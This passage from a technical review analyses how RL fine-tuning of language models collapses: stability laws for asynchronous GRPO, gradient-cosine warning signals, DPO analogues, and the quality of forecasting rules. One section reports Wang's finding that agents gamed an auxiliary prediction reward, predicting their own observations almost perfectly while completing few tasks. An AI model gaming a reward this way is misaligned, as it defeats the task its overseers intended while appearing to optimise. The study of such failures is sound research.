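The noise limit for 12 values is 0.58, so only Team A's value at a shift of 3 stands out. Even a perfect cycle must begin its third repetition before the value at a shift of 6 exceeds the limit. The variance is the same for both teams, which shows a weakness in how Chen and colleagues measure cycling. They use the variance of the policy's probabilities over time. Variance does not depend on the order of the rounds, so a slow drift can score as highly as a cycle.

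Minibatch noise makes detection harder. If an oscillation that changes sign every step accounts for a tenth of the variance in a logged metric, the autocorrelation between consecutive steps is about −0.1, which takes 400 steps to distinguish from noise. A one-epoch DPO run may last only 470 steps. In the quadratic example with a loop gain of 2.4, the error grows tenfold in seven steps. Autocorrelation can therefore reveal a run that hovers at the stability limit, but it is too slow to catch one that crosses the limit suddenly.

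Measuring the same pairs every time removes much of the noise, but smoothing or differencing the curve can create false patterns. A ten-step moving average of pure noise has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9, and the differences between successive noise values have a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.5, which looks like a sign flip.

### Delay and collapse in asynchronous GRPO

The best quantitative prediction of collapse comes from reinforcement learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and a checker gives each a reward r of 0 or 1. GRPO then computes an advantage for each response,

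A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation),

and makes responses with a positive advantage more likely.

Generating long responses is slow, so many systems do it on separate machines while training continues. Those machines refresh their copy of the policy only every S updates, so the samples are up to S − 1 updates old. This staleness acts as a delay in the feedback loop.

Delay can make training unstable. Suppose the gradient depended only on the old copy. All S updates between refreshes would then repeat the same correction. For a quadratic loss with curvature h and learning rate η, these updates would together multiply the error by 1 − Sηh. The loop would be stable only if Sηh were below 2, so doubling the interval between refreshes would halve the largest stable learning rate.

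Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, tested this trade-off on mathematics problems. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters at S = 8, 16 and 32, and Qwen3-8B at S = 16. They defined collapse as an abrupt, severe drop in the average training reward.

| Learning rate η | Llama models, step of collapse | Llama settings that stayed stable | Qwen3-8B, step of collapse |
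|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | none | 64 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | none | 128 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 160 | S = 8 | 320 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 320 | S = 8 and 16 | none in about 800 steps |

For Qwen3-8B, the step at which collapse occurred, multiplied by the learning rate, was 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ at all three larger rates. For both Llama models, it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ in every run that collapsed, whatever the value of S.

The product Sη determined whether a run collapsed at all. Every Llama run with Sη up to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ was stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or above collapsed. In further tests of the 3-billion-parameter model at S = 32, runs with Sη up to 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ continued for about 1,400 steps without collapsing, more than twice as long as the Llama constant predicts. The Llama boundary also classifies the four Qwen runs correctly, but the Llama constant predicts that they would collapse in half the time they actually took.

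In these results, lowering the learning rate sometimes prevented collapse and sometimes only delayed it. At S = 32, lowering the Llama learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ allowed ten times as many steps before collapse. Lowering it slightly further, to 8 × 10⁻⁸, prevented collapse over the period tested.

### Where the two laws come from

Song and colleagues derive that the error stale samples add to the gradient is at most proportional to how far the policy has moved since the last refresh, and so to η times the age of the samples. Averaged over a refresh cycle, this bound is proportional to η(S − 1)/2.

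They then assume that the error pushes the policy further in the direction it was already moving. Let s, between 0 and 1, measure how consistently the updates point that way. With a loop gain G proportional to η(S − 1)/2, one of their examples gives

s ← Gs / √(1 + G²s²).

If G is below 1, s decays to zero. If G is above 1, s settles at √(1 − 1/G²) and the policy keeps drifting. The limit is 1 rather than 2 because the feedback reinforces the movement. Since G is nearly proportional to Sη, this limit gives the stability boundary.

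The last step concerns speed. Because AdamW largely cancels gradient size, a fully consistent drift covers a distance of about vη per step, for some constant v. If training collapses once the policy has moved a distance R from its start, then

t · η = R/v,

and S drops out.

The example formula for s is too gradual to fit the data. Just above the measured boundary, at S = 32 and η = 10⁻⁷, G is at most 1.25, so the drift has at most 60 per cent of its full speed. At S = 8 and η = 10⁻⁶, the drift has 90 to 94 per cent of its full speed. The product tη should therefore be at least 1.5 times as large in the first case, but the recorded times give a ratio of at most 1.33. To fit the data, the feedback would have to jump to nearly full strength as soon as it passed the threshold. Song and colleagues show that their theory permits such a jump, but they did not measure one or test whether the stale-sample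 error reinforces the drift.

The collapse times agree exactly partly because of rounding, since the recorded times are multiples of S. The simplest version of the theory fits one constant per setup, and the data still constrain it precisely, to between 2.88 and 3.20 × 10⁻⁵ for Llama and between 6.08 and 6.40 × 10⁻⁵ for Qwen. Most settings had only one run, but at S = 32 three random seeds gave identical collapse times for the larger Llama model.

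### A signal that rises late

The law predicts collapse from the settings alone. The cosine between successive gradients is a possible warning sign in the logs. It is near 0 when the gradients are unrelated and 1 when they point the same way. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on samples 8 steps old, and the cosine spiked around step 180, before the reward fell at step 220. With samples 16 steps old, the cosine rose by step 80 and training collapsed at step 150. The paper calls this rise a leading indicator and a likely cause of the instability.

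Later runs by Song and colleagues, one of whom is *GAC*'s first author, make the signal look less useful. At learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and above, the cosine was high for much of the short run. Near the stability boundary, it first fell to about 0.05, as in a healthy run, and in all three seeds it rose again only shortly before the collapse. Stable runs also had a high cosine early on, while their reward was climbing. Neither an early rise nor a long quiet period therefore reliably indicates whether a run will collapse.

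One explanation is that the cosine mainly reflects the parameters with the noisiest gradients. Parameters with small, steady gradients hardly affect it, but AdamW rescales those gradients and can still move the parameters far.

When the step size is too large, training overshoots and the gradient along the sharpest direction reverses at every step, which pushes the cosine towards −1. The cosine in these runs is positive, so the collapse looks more like one-way drift than oscillation.

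### What would have to change for offline DPO

Offline DPO has no stale samples in this sense. During training, the policy moves further from the one that generated the responses, but the loss treats those responses as fixed data, so their age adds no error to the gradient. Offline DPO has no equivalent of the stability boundary because it has no refresh interval S.

The second law could have a DPO counterpart, because DPO runs also use AdamW and can drift steadily in one direction. When the learning rate changes during training, the sum of the learning rates so far would replace tη. For a 470-step epoch with a peak of 10⁻⁶, a short warm-up and a cosine decay, that sum is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, seven times the Llama constant. The GRPO numbers do not carry over, so DPO would need its own constant for each model and dataset.

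A constant product of collapse time and learning rate would also be less informative in DPO than in GRPO. When steps are small, changing the learning rate mostly changes how fast training moves along the same path, so any event on that path, harmful or not, happens at roughly the same sum of learning rates. GRPO's law is more informative because it includes a boundary below which collapse does not happen. Online DPO that trains on responses from an older copy of the policy does have a refresh interval, so it would be a better setting for testing both laws.

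### Smooth training and final quality

A steadier training curve does not necessarily lead to a better model. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured both steadiness and model quality in PPO training of Gemma-2-9B. Their method divides the reward for a response among its sentences, then among the words in each sentence. They measured oscillation as the absolute change in the PPO objective from one logged step to the next, averaged over three random seeds.

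In the first 1,000 steps, this average was 0.0113 for standard RLHF and 0.0010 for their method. Between steps 5,000 and 6,000, the gap was much smaller, at 0.0111 against 0.0072. The reported spread for the 0.0010 figure is ±0.0130, which cannot be a standard deviation across three seeds. Absolute changes are never negative, so three values averaging 0.0010 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.0017, and it is unclear how much the seeds differed.

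The measure also cannot separate oscillation from noise, since random fluctuations produce large step-to-step changes too. Nor did it predict quality well among variants of the method:

| How the variant divides the reward | Average change in objective | Wins against standard RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.00101 | 53.3 |
| Equally within each sentence | 0.00132 | 48.5 |
| Simpler weighting of words | 0.00192 | 52.9 |
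| By sentence length | 0.00229 | 51.1 |
| Equally across sentences | 0.00622 | 51.4 |

The full method is the smoothest and the best, but the second smoothest variant has the fewest wins. The rank correlation between oscillation and wins is −0.3, but five variants are too few for this to mean much. Chen, Zhu and colleagues say that differences in reward curves during training do not necessarily lead to large differences in final preference scores.

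### Forecasts made before the failure

The closest thing to a forecasting test comes from work on GRPO. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on simulated household tasks and gave them a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. When every attempt in a group failed, the attempts differed only in this extra reward. Dividing by the standard deviation then scaled that difference up to full size, however small the reward's coefficient. The agents learned to predict their observations almost perfectly but completed very few tasks.

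Wang's warning rule detected all three collapses in held-out test runs, between 13 and 73 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. With only three collapses tested, the true detection rate could still be below 40 per cent. False alarms also matter more when failures are rare. If 5 per cent of runs fail and the rule detects them all, a false alarm rate of one in eleven means only about 37 per cent of alarms are correct.

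Other proposed warnings for reinforcement learning have had less testing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises watching for a steady fall in entropy, a collapse in the spread of rewards, and spikes in KL divergence and gradient size. It gives the usual warning time as 30 to 100 steps. But *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) found that entropy rose sharply as the reward began to collapse. These may be different failures, so an entropy alarm would need both an upper and a lower limit. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) set entropy thresholds on Qwen models, but the diagnostic failed on average on a DeepSeek model. In *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026), the earliest sign was often a growing mismatch between the training and text-generation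 systems. Offline DPO lacks this signal because it generates no text during training.

No study appears to have forecast a DPO failure from training logs before it happened. Xu and colleagues explicitly exclude using the margin to predict a model's quality. The DPO loss is a poor substitute. It is not comparable between runs with different values of β, and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) found that checkpoints with a higher evaluation loss tended to have better win rates, so stopping at the lowest loss selected a worse model.

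A forecasting test for DPO would also need a precise definition of failure. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* defines collapse as the reward falling below half its current value within 50 steps and staying there for at least ten. Offline DPO produces no such reward during training, so a test for safety training could instead use a lasting fall in the refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful prompts. Developers can measure this rate by running the model on the prompts every few dozen steps.
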